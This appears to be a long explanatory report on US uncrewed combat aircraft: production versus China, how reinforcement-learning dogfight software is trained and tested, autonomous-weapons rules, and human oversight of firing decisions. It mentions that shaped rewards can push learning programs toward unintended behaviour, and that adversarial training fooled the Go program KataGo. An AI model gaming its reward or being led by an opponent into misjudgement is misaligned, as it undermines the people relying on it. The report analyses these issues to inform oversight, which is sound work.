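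The cruise missiles also need jet engines. Buying 28,000 missiles in five years means about 5,600 engines a year, compared with 117 for the CCAs. The engines are not interchangeable. GE Aerospace and Kratos are developing one with 800 pounds of thrust for cruise missiles and another with 1,500 pounds for reusable or expendable CCAs, while the first CCAs need about 3,000 pounds. But engines of every size require precision castings, bearings and skilled machinists, and suppliers will tend to prioritize the larger order. Missile production could therefore limit CCA production, or it could pay for new engine factories that later benefit both.

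There should be enough commercial engines for the planned purchases. A CCA has one engine and most business jets have two, so 117 CCAs need about as many engines as 58 business jets. A wartime surge would be harder, because the engine makers would have to expand along with Anduril and General Atomics.

### China's factories

If the side with more factories wins, China has the advantage. Its car industry built about 34 million vehicles in 2025, more than three times as many as America's, and its companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones. Outside analysts estimate that it builds about 100 to 120 J-20 crewed stealth fighters a year. The Pentagon asked to buy 47 F-35s for fiscal 2026. Lockheed makes many more, but most of the rest go to foreign customers. In September 2025 China paraded several types of jet-powered uncrewed combat aircraft through Beijing, but it has published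 no production figures for them.

China also supplies materials that American factories need. It makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in electric motors, sensors and missile guidance. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including samarium and dysprosium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. American aircraft that use commercial parts can be more exposed to such controls, because civilian suppliers have had less reason to avoid Chinese materials.

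The design choices that help Anduril would help a Chinese manufacturer even more. If almost any machine shop can make the Fury's landing gear, the country with more machine shops has the advantage. The United States would do better to compete on engines, missiles, sensors and good software, which a large car industry can't easily copy, and to count its allies' factories along with its own.

Aerospace is still harder for China than its car production suggests. Its C919 airliner depends on engines from a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran, and in 2025 the United States briefly suspended exports of them. The manufacturer delivered about 15 C919s that year, after first planning for 75. The airliner's troubles show that a huge manufacturing economy can still fall short because it lacks a few parts that are hard to make. They don't show that China would struggle to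 build uncrewed fighters, because its military jets use Chinese engines and get priority at the best factories.

A simpler uncrewed fighter needs fewer of those parts, so China's advantage in volume is most likely to matter for this kind of aircraft. The United States can't expect to win simply by having more of them, but it could still gain from building them, because otherwise it would face China's output with fewer aircraft of its own.

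## What the flying and fighting software can do

Software has beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights since 2020, and in 2026 it flew several CCAs in formation. There is much less public evidence of how it performs against an enemy who jams its sensors and tries to fool it.

### From a sensor reading to a turn

Suppose an F-22 pilot orders a CCA far ahead to intercept an unidentified jet. The CCA's infrared sensor picks up a warm spot about 50 kilometres away. The sensor measures direction well but can't measure distance directly. At that range, a bearing accurate to a tenth of a degree gives the target's sideways position to within about 90 metres, but the distance estimate could be wrong by many kilometres.

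Fusion software combines this bearing with other data, such as the F-22's radar or a bearing from a second CCA, whose line of sight crosses the first. It produces a track, an estimate of where the target is and how it is moving. An error at this stage affects every later step. If two sensors detect the same jet and the software counts two, the CCA will plan for a second jet that doesn't exist.

Mission autonomy takes the track and the pilot's order and chooses a position for the aircraft. It might send the aircraft wide to approach from the side and stay out of reach of the target's missiles until it has a good shot. Its output can be just a heading, an altitude and a speed. Flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and throttle to follow these commands, and corrects for gusts many times a second. A separate safety monitor compares the aircraft's path with fixed limits, such as a minimum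 altitude or a minimum distance from friendly aircraft, and overrides any command that would break them. A person must still decide whether to fire the missile.

Because of these layers, "autonomous flight" can mean very different things. *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports an October milestone for another company's aircraft. Flying without a person at the controls is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the software can choose a good tactic.

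### How a program learns to dogfight

Programmers can write tactics as rules. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several rule-based opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the DARPA competition of the same name. One of them could brake sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy would overshoot. Engineers can read and check such rules, but they have to think of every situation in advance.

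Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error instead. At each step the program receives the state (the positions, speeds and angles of both aircraft), chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to a high total reward become more likely.

Lockheed Martin's entry is a well-documented example, thanks to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The program set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle of a simulated F-16 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was:

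D = (3000 − d) / 2500

Here d is the distance in feet. Damage is 1 per second at 500 feet, half that at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet or closer than 500 feet. The competition's reward depended on the total damage dealt, so it favoured getting close and aiming well but did not indicate how to reach that position.

An untrained program almost never gets its opponent into the cone by chance, so it receives almost no rewards to learn from. Reward shaping gives it points for useful intermediate steps. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) includes a simple example for missile combat, a reward of −d/10,000 at each step, where d is the distance to the opponent. The penalty is 1 at a distance of 10,000 and 0.1 at 1,000, so the program learns to close in. It receives the final reward only if a missile destroys the opponent, so ramming does not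 earn that reward.

DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend, and that these rewards limit the program to the kinds of solution the designers already had in mind. APL preferred curriculum learning, in which the program masters an easy version of the task before moving to harder ones.

APL trained each new version of its program by self-play, against a library of older versions, and matched it with the stronger ones more often. Once the new version won often enough, APL added it to the library and began training the next. The variety of opponents kept the program from learning to beat only one style of flying.

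Lockheed's method also rewarded experimentation, which discouraged the program from settling on the first tactic that worked. It maximised the expected sum of r + αH over all steps, where r is the ordinary reward, H measures how random the policy's choices are, and α sets how much randomness counts. Lockheed trained three specialist policies this way, plus a fourth that switched between them as the fight changed.

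### Perfect information and guns only

The trials ended in August 2020 with a match between a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, and an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The program won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL. Lockheed's program finished second in the tournament and also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

The simulator gave both programs the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, without sensor errors. The human pilot saw much the same data through a virtual-reality headset but couldn't feel the aircraft move. Heron's program scored with head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA officials told viewers that the programs had shown they could handle a simple one-on-one gunfight, but that AI was far from ready to take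 over from pilots in combat.

The trials showed that software could outfly an expert pilot when it had complete information and only flying and aiming mattered. They left out missiles, jamming, deception and any third aircraft. Later tests removed some of these simplifications.

### From the simulator to a real jet

A policy trained in simulation can fail in a real aircraft because the simulator is slightly inaccurate, for example in the engine's response time or the delay in a sensor reading. Developers can vary these values during training so that the policy doesn't depend on any exact value. They then compare real flights with the simulation, correct the simulator and retrain the policy.

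DARPA and the Air Force did much of this work on the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it while safety pilots sit on board. DARPA said its teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but DARPA didn't say who won. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, and the safety pilots never had to take over.

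The Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. The software therefore didn't have to find its opponent, which it would have to do in a war. The flights also involved only two aircraft and no live weapons.

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence AI company, tested Helsing's Centaur software in combat beyond visual range. Over three flights, Centaur steered a Gripen E and signalled to the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Saab varied the starting distance and speed, and also cut off the data that a command centre would normally supply. This made the test more realistic than a dogfight with a shared datalink. But Centaur faced one opponent at a time, nobody fired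 a real missile, and Saab published no score against human pilots.

In April 2026 the X-62A flew with a live infrared sensor in a test called HAVE HEAT. The software used the sensor's data to steer towards a real T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This removed the main limitation of the 2023 dogfights, in which the target had to report its own position. Infrared sensors are also immune to radio jamming and don't emit a signal that could give away the aircraft. But clouds can block them, and a single T-38 is much easier to follow than a group of fighters releasing flares. The intercepts ended with the X-62A in a good position, without a missile launch.

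The X-62A's next upgrade will add a radar, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed has used the aircraft to work on evading missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* suggests that such software could first enter service as an aid in crewed fighters, where it would recommend or carry out a pre-authorised escape manoeuvre. If so, crewed jets would also get some of the benefit of better combat software.

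### What the CCAs have flown

The CCAs began flying with mission autonomy in early 2026. In February, General Atomics' aircraft flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program, and Anduril's flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice (The Aviationist, *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs*, 2026). Both aircraft have also fired missiles (Trevithick, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, 2026; Rogoway, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, 2026). Shield AI says Hivemind flew multiple Air Force CCAs in formation in October (Comoglio, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, 2026).

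| Date in 2026 | Aircraft | What happened | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | YFQ-42A | Flew with Sidekick | Weapons, formation flying |
| 24 February | YFQ-44A | Flew with Hivemind and Lattice in one sortie | Weapons, formation flying |
| July | YFQ-44A | Fired an AMRAAM from under its wing | A physical target |
| 26 October | Several CCAs | Flew in formation with Hivemind | Live missiles |
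| November | YFQ-42A | Fired an AMRAAM from an internal bay | A physical target |

In the July test, Anduril's software received a track for a simulated target, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. The test therefore covered the steps from order to launch, but not finding or hitting an enemy. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat had gone further by each firing at a real target drone. The Australian missile successfully engaged its target. These shots are better evidence for the sensors and missiles than for the software's tactics, because a target drone doesn't fight back.

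The October flight came closest to the CCA's intended job. The aircraft used tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Holding a formation while carrying out a tactic shows that the aircraft can coordinate, but it doesn't show whether the tactic would beat a skilled opponent.

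The largest gap in the public record is how well the software copes with jamming and deception. The Air Force may have tested it against both in secret, since publishing the results would help an enemy. Without those results, outsiders have no basis for assuming that the software can handle either.

### Fighting at long range and in teams

AI now routinely flies mock dogfights, and DARPA's next goal is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Combat at that range matters most for a missile carrier. It depends less on quick reactions than dogfighting does, and more on judgement under uncertainty, because firing early may waste a missile while waiting may bring the fighter within the enemy's range.

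*BVR Sim* (2026), which introduces an open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, lists several reasons why such combat is hard to learn. A fight can involve hundreds of decisions before anyone wins or loses, so it is hard to tell which ones affected the result. In a team, each aircraft's teammates are learning too, so a choice that worked earlier in training may later fail. The aircraft may also have different sensors and performance, and each has only a partial view of the battle.

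The simulator's designers separated tactics from the work of keeping the aircraft stable. The learning program gives tactical commands, and a conventional controller, which runs at a faster rate, carries them out. A command therefore means the same thing in a light drone as in a heavy fighter. Lockheed's 2020 program moved the control surfaces itself, so it would have needed retraining for a different aircraft.

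*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines MAPPO, a standard method for training teams, with evolutionary algorithms, which keep the better policies from a population and vary them. The opponents became harder as training went on. In simulated team fights, the combined method won more often than MAPPO alone and learned faster and more steadily. This is useful progress in training, but beating another algorithm in a simulator doesn't show that a program would beat trained pilots, who may jam its sensors or do something the simulator can't represent.

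Research on the board game Go shows that even very strong software can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program was otherwise a poor Go player, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by steering it into positions it misjudged. KataGo could see the whole board, whereas a fighter's software must work with incomplete data that the enemy can falsify. Training against deceptive opponents should help, but only with tricks that the developers or their training programs have found.

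In December 2025, the Navy also used Hivemind to fly two BQM-177A target drones together off California (Shield AI, 2026). A Navy official called it the service's first fully autonomous flight on a mission beyond visual range of the remote operator (NAVAIR, 2026). "Beyond visual range" here refers to the distance from the operator, not from an enemy, so the flight provides little evidence about long-range combat.

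### Software sold separately

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard that lets the Air Force buy mission software separately from aircraft. All mission software suppliers have to follow it. The software might request a turn or a sensor search in a standard form, and each manufacturer makes its aircraft respond to that request. Another company's software can then make the same request without needing code to move that aircraft's control surfaces.

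In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force said it had shown the architecture working on two aircraft with software from two companies (*Air Force validates open architecture*). But each company's program flew on a different aircraft, so this didn't prove that either program could run on both. The flight that put Hivemind and Lattice on one YFQ-44A was a better test of swapping one supplier's software for another's. According to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), the common standard made integrating Hivemind fast, but the work still took Anduril and Shield AI several months.

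Officials said in July 2024 that five companies were working on the software but didn't name them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. The Air Force confirmed Collins and Shield AI in February 2026. Anduril had learned in mid-2025 that it would not advance in the competition, and it rebuilt its software at its own expense, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software*. The new version first flew on 24 February 2026, and in June the Air Force selected Anduril alongside the other two companies.

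In June, the Air Force awarded six-year contracts that let it buy software licences from any of six companies: Anduril, Shield AI, Collins, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Only Anduril, Shield AI and Collins also received money for the first of two six-month development phases. After the first phase, the Air Force will measure each program against what it needs for initial service and keep one or two companies. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 and hold a large fly-off after three years, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*.

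Anduril's return suggests that the competition is real, because a losing company could catch up and re-enter within a year. Competition will be harder to sustain once one program is in service. Pilots will have learned how it behaves and the Air Force will have test data on it, so a rival will need to be much better to justify a switch. If Anduril wins, General Atomics will also have to share details of its aircraft with a direct competitor. That is easier to manage because the government owns the standard, but the Air Force will still have to enforce it.

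### What an update can change

The premise that software matters more than the airframe is most convincing when the aircraft need to make different decisions. An update between sorties could make them search a different area, fly farther apart or recognise a newly discovered enemy radar. Updates can also correct faults, such as the autopilot error behind General Atomics' April crash. Flights resumed about a month later, DefenseScoop reports, which is much faster than redesigning a wing.

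Better decisions can partly make up for a small payload. If a CCA carries two missiles, each with a 40 percent chance of hitting, it averages 0.8 hits per sortie. If better software chooses shots more carefully and raises that chance to 60 percent, the average becomes 1.2, the same as carrying a third missile at the old hit rate. But the aircraft still can't attack more than two targets per sortie.

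Sensors have physical limits too. For a radar that uses the same antenna to send and receive at a given wavelength, the maximum detection range follows this relationship:

R ∝ (P × A² × σ)^(1/4)

R is the range, P is the transmitted power, A is the area of the antenna and σ is the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy it reflects back. A smaller aircraft has room only for a smaller antenna. If both the area and the power are halved, range falls by about 40 percent. To recover the lost range, the software would have to detect echoes one-eighth as strong. Doubling the radar's sensitivity through better processing would add only 19 percent to its range. Software can also combine data from several CCAs, which can do better together than one alone, but they need datalinks that still work under jamming.

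The Fury carries its missiles under its wings, while General Atomics' aircraft can carry them inside, and Rogoway argues that this difference could decide whether an aircraft survives near the enemy. By the same formula, an enemy radar could detect an aircraft from about 1.8 times as far away if external missiles made its radar cross-section ten times larger. Software can't change where the missiles are carried, but it can choose a route that keeps the aircraft's least visible side towards the radar.

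Software can save fuel by planning a good route, but an aircraft's range depends mainly on its weight, engine, shape and fuel capacity. Anduril says the Fury can fly combat missions considerably farther from its base than current crewed fighters can. If that is right, the extra range comes from the airframe rather than the software.

The premise therefore holds when both aircraft can reach the fight, detect the enemy and carry a useful weapon. The one with better software should then win more often, and its lead can grow without a new production line. The premise fails when one aircraft can't reach the target area, or when the enemy sees it early enough to shoot first. The advantage from software may also be brief, because the enemy can update its own. Copying a program into 500 aircraft also copies its weaknesses, so an enemy that discovers how to fool one CCA may be able to fool them all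 until the next update.

### Testing behaviour that nobody wrote

Engineers normally certify flight software by tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and testing that code. A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers set during training, so no single line of code makes it turn left when a missile approaches. Retraining can also change how the network acts in situations the engineers weren't trying to fix.

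Flight tests alone can't establish how reliable the software is. If a program completes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Even if all 27 HAVE HEAT intercepts had been independent and successful, the failure rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or nearly 900 flights with the same number of intercepts per flight. Even then, the result would apply only to similar targets in similar conditions.

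Developers can test the software in millions of simulated engagements, provided that the simulator is accurate. They can search for the engagements that go wrong and fly a small sample to check whether the real aircraft behaves as predicted. Live tests are most useful when they contradict the simulator, because they show where its results can't be trusted. A new enemy jammer is harder to simulate because engineers may know little about how it works.

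The safety monitor avoids part of the problem, because engineers can write it as conventional code and certify it once, while the learned program behind it keeps changing. In April 2026, alongside HAVE HEAT, the X-62A team tested improved rules of this kind, which keep an aircraft within limits its users set. Such rules work well for hazards that engineers can define exactly, such as the ground or the edge of a test range, but they don't prevent poor tactics. An aircraft that obeys every limit may still fire at a decoy or leave its wingman exposed, and the Air Force has to measure how often that happens again after each major update.

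## Who decides to fire, and how people supervise the aircraft

A CCA that obeys every safety limit can still attack the wrong target, so air forces must decide how much of a missile shot to leave to software. The US Air Force has said that people will oversee its weapons, but US policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and jamming, the speed of combat and the number of aircraft make that harder.

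### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose a CCA flying 80 kilometres ahead of an F-35 has an enemy fighter within missile range.

With a human in the loop, the software proposes a shot, and the CCA fires only after the F-35 pilot has checked the target and agreed. With a human on the loop, the software gives the pilot a ten-second warning before firing, and the pilot can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the CCA fires under permission that a commander gave earlier, and nobody can intervene.

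A pilot who is too busy to answer therefore prevents the shot when in the loop and allows it when on the loop.

Analysts sometimes use the terms more loosely. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 study of how to control CCAs, describes humans as still "in the loop" when they write the rules of engagement into the software for an autonomous mission. In that case, no one has to approve each shot.

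### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones to a human on the loop.

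A great deal depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy aircraft does, but a particular model of aircraft does not. Applied to a CCA, the definitions work out roughly like this:

| Order to the CCA | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review if the CCA can do no more than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at that aircraft | Pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack that formation of four | Pilot selects the group, software assigns the missiles | Semi-autonomous | No |
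| Shoot down missiles aimed at our aircraft, unless I stop you | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, under an exemption for defence |
| Attack any fighter of this type in this area, unless I stop you | Software | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same, with no way to stop the attack | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

A semi-autonomous CCA could find, identify and track the enemy, rank the selected targets and time the shot. The pilot might only have to tap once on a formation to select it.

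The directive requires every weapon in the table to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), the phrase has been unchanged since 2012 and is central to the American position in United Nations talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving it ambiguous when it had the chance to clarify it.

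The ambiguity has confused even officials. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this, though it may be what the military does in practice. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 edition, lists the requirement as a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). When that edition came out, he told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

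The directive requires the undersecretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. A second approval is required before the weapon is fielded, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". The directive binds only the Defense Department, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights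 Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

A CCA could change category without any visible change to the aircraft. CSIS noted in 2024 that a fairly minor software update might turn a CCA from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and that the government had not said whether the aircraft would go through senior review. Officials who decide that a weapon is exempt from that review must document the reason.

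Approval could also slow the updates that make software attractive. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the reviewers approved. The head of the CCA experimental unit hopes to fix software faults overnight. Small corrections could be made that quickly, but a new way of choosing targets could require another review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials. Reviewers could approve a range of behaviour in advance, but they would know less about what they had approved if the range were wider.

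### Changes in 2026

The 2023 rules may not govern CCAs for long. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The memorandum leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for how they use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, contrast this with accountability to outside regulators.

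The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that earlier in the year the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The government's position is that it, rather than a supplier, decides what military software may do.

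The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would make the review process a legal requirement. Systems would need a way for operators to supervise them and end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy that adapts, although the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will pass.

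The chain of command may change too. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Who may release a CCA's weapons

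The Air Force's public statements on human control of weapons are general. After a flight in the X-62A in May 2024, Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, told the Associated Press that people would always oversee the system when it used weapons. But in November 2023 he had told *The New York Times* that whether people had to make each decision could be the difference between winning and losing. The two statements are compatible if people can oversee the system without approving each shot.

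Later descriptions of the programme suggest closer human control. The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2025 that CCAs would take direction from human pilots and that Anduril's aircraft was "designed to be semi-autonomous". If Anduril used the term as the directive defines it, a person has to select every target or target group. In the July 2026 missile test, an operator ordered the attack.

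An air force must also decide who has the authority to fire. It could be the pilot of the nearest fighter, the leader of the formation or an officer on the ground, and they could disagree. There also needs to be a rule for what happens if the person in charge is shot down. A second pilot could take over the autonomous aircraft, but would need to know immediately which targets the first had already approved.

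### From the order to the launch

The pilot first gives an order by tapping a tablet or speaking. Looking down at a tablet takes attention away from the sky, and a voice system may get the words wrong when the pilot is breathing hard in an oxygen mask. The CCA can repeat the order back for confirmation, which takes a few seconds.

The order then travels over a datalink. A radio signal covers 80 kilometres in about a quarter of a millisecond, so any noticeable delay comes from relays, crowded networks and people. Jamming is a bigger problem, and it gets worse as the CCA flies further ahead. For similar antennas and an unobstructed path, the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal is:

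J/S = (Pj / Ps) × (ds / dj)²

Pj and Ps are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and dj and ds are their distances from the CCA. If the F-35 is 80 kilometres behind the CCA and an equally powerful jammer is 40 kilometres ahead of it, the jamming reaches the CCA four times as strong as the pilot's signal. If the jammer is ten times as powerful as the transmitter, the jamming is 40 times as strong. Engineers can offset much of this disadvantage with antennas that receive from only one direction and signals that spread over many frequencies, but the aircraft that most needs instructions is usually where reception is worst.

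Next the CCA makes a plan and shows the pilot a summary. The two aircraft may have different data about the battle. If the CCA's software has the labels of two nearby jets swapped relative to the F-35's display, the pilot can approve an attack on an enemy while the missile goes to a friendly jet. Sending the target's position and heading along with its label would catch many such errors. An overloaded pilot may also approve whatever the software proposes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the lethal decision increasingly lies in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, wherever the weapon is. The House bill would address part of this problem by requiring guidelines for AI that recommends attacks, even when a person makes the final decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

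A pilot needs time to approve each shot, and several requests can arrive together. Two jets flying towards each other, each at Mach 0.9, get about 530 metres closer every second. If four CCAs request permission to fire at once and the pilot spends ten seconds on each, the last request is answered after 40 seconds, when the enemy is about 21 kilometres closer. The pilot could approve all four shots together in ten seconds, but would give each one less attention.

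After launch, the missile steers itself for at least the last part of its flight. The directive treats such homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. A friendly jet that crosses the area half a minute after launch can still be in danger, even though the pilot's decision was right when it was made.

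### When the link is lost

Reconnaissance drones that lose contact normally follow a preprogrammed route, circle for a while and then fly home. That works for a Global Hawk, but if a CCA did the same in combat, the enemy could remove it from the fight by jamming it, without firing a missile. The enemy could also ambush it if its route home was predictable.

The CCA could instead continue its last task. If the pilot had already selected a target and the CCA still had a continuous track of it, attacking that target would fit the directive's definition of semi-autonomous, but choosing a new one would not. The 2012 edition stated this explicitly for uncrewed aircraft with lost or degraded communications. The 2023 edition doesn't, but its definition leads to the same result. An autonomous weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get more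 input from an operator, and without a link it can only stop.

Permission to fire also goes out of date. A fighter at Mach 0.9 travels about 80 kilometres in five minutes, so an order to attack "the aircraft north of the island" may soon describe a different aircraft. The safest arrangement is to tie consent to one continuous track and cancel it if the CCA loses that track. Without consent to fire, the CCA could still search, jam, act as a decoy or rejoin the formation.

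The Air Force has not published what its CCAs do in these cases, and with good reason, because an enemy who knew the rule could plan around it. The directive at least requires realistic tests, and developers must plan for causes of failure including jamming, decoys and degraded communications.

### Cockpit or command centre

The person directing a CCA does not have to be in a fighter. CSIS compared control from the cockpit with control from a command centre in three fictional campaigns against an equally strong enemy. It judged each mission on tactical responsiveness (the ability to adapt quickly to nearby events) and operational effectiveness (the ability to concentrate forces on the goals of the whole campaign).

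The study favours control from the cockpit for sweeps against enemy fighters and attacks on air defences. In one example, two F-35s, each with four CCAs, meet more enemy aircraft than expected. The flight leader orders the CCAs to jam and harass the enemy while the F-35s pull back and reassess. The study favours a command centre, which can combine aircraft with ships and ground-based missiles, for defence against missiles over a wide area and for most attacks on supply lines. It suggests giving control of strikes close to friendly troops to the soldier on the ground who already directs air strikes there.

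A command centre can also take aircraft away from a pilot who needs them. In a CSIS scenario, commanders learn that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles from a formation of F-35s. The commanders send the formation's CCAs to protect it, and the F-35s carry on at greater risk.

The study's scenarios are thought experiments, useful for working out what to test. Pilots and commanders didn't try the two arrangements for the study, and the civilian scholar and three serving colonels who wrote it call for wargames and exercises in which they would. The preference for command centres also assumes that the centres can communicate with the CCAs. A fighter pilot 80 kilometres away may still be able to reach the aircraft when an officer 2,000 kilometres away can't.

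### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Researchers who study the control of several robots by one person use a simple estimate:

N = f × (A + I) / I

N is the number of aircraft, A is how long each can work alone, I is how long the pilot needs to give it new instructions, and f is the share of the pilot's time available for this. If each CCA needs 10 seconds of attention and then works alone for 50 seconds, a person with nothing else to do could direct six.

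An experiment that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported in 2007 suggested that people perform much worse once they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. In it, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised eight, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them in flight. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly among those supervising 16.

A fighter pilot must also fly a jet. If that takes half the pilot's time, only 20 percent is left below the 70 percent limit, and the pilot can supervise one aircraft instead of six. To direct the two CCAs per fighter in the Air Force's notional plan, the pilot would need each to work alone for 90 seconds at a time. The five in Luckey's formation would each need to work alone for four minutes. These figures are illustrations, and as averages they understate the workload at busy moments, because the aircraft will probably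 all need help at once. They still show why larger formations depend on better mission autonomy.

The experiment's missiles operated largely on their own and the participants sat at desks, so the figure of 12 doesn't show how many aircraft an F-35 pilot could manage. Flight demonstrations have been much smaller. In 2024 Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa had a battle manager in one jet use a touchscreen to direct two AI-controlled jets in simulated air combat. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a full demonstration of crewed and uncrewed teaming was still ahead, and the F-22 pilot who directed an FQ-44 the next month commanded only that one aircraft. None of these tests measured how well a pilot can direct a group of CCAs while under attack.

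### How much pilots trust the software

Pilots who don't trust a CCA will check everything it does, which uses up the time its autonomy was supposed to save, while pilots who trust it too much will approve shots they should reject.

The best evidence from working fighter pilots concerns a simpler system. Since 2014, F-16s have carried software that takes control and pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground. Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about it and reported in 2017 that they generally trusted it, partly because they knew it had saved lives, but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. That is encouraging, but the software has one narrow job, which every pilot agrees is worth doing. Good pilots disagree about whether to fire at an uncertain target, and it is harder to show afterwards that the decision was correct.

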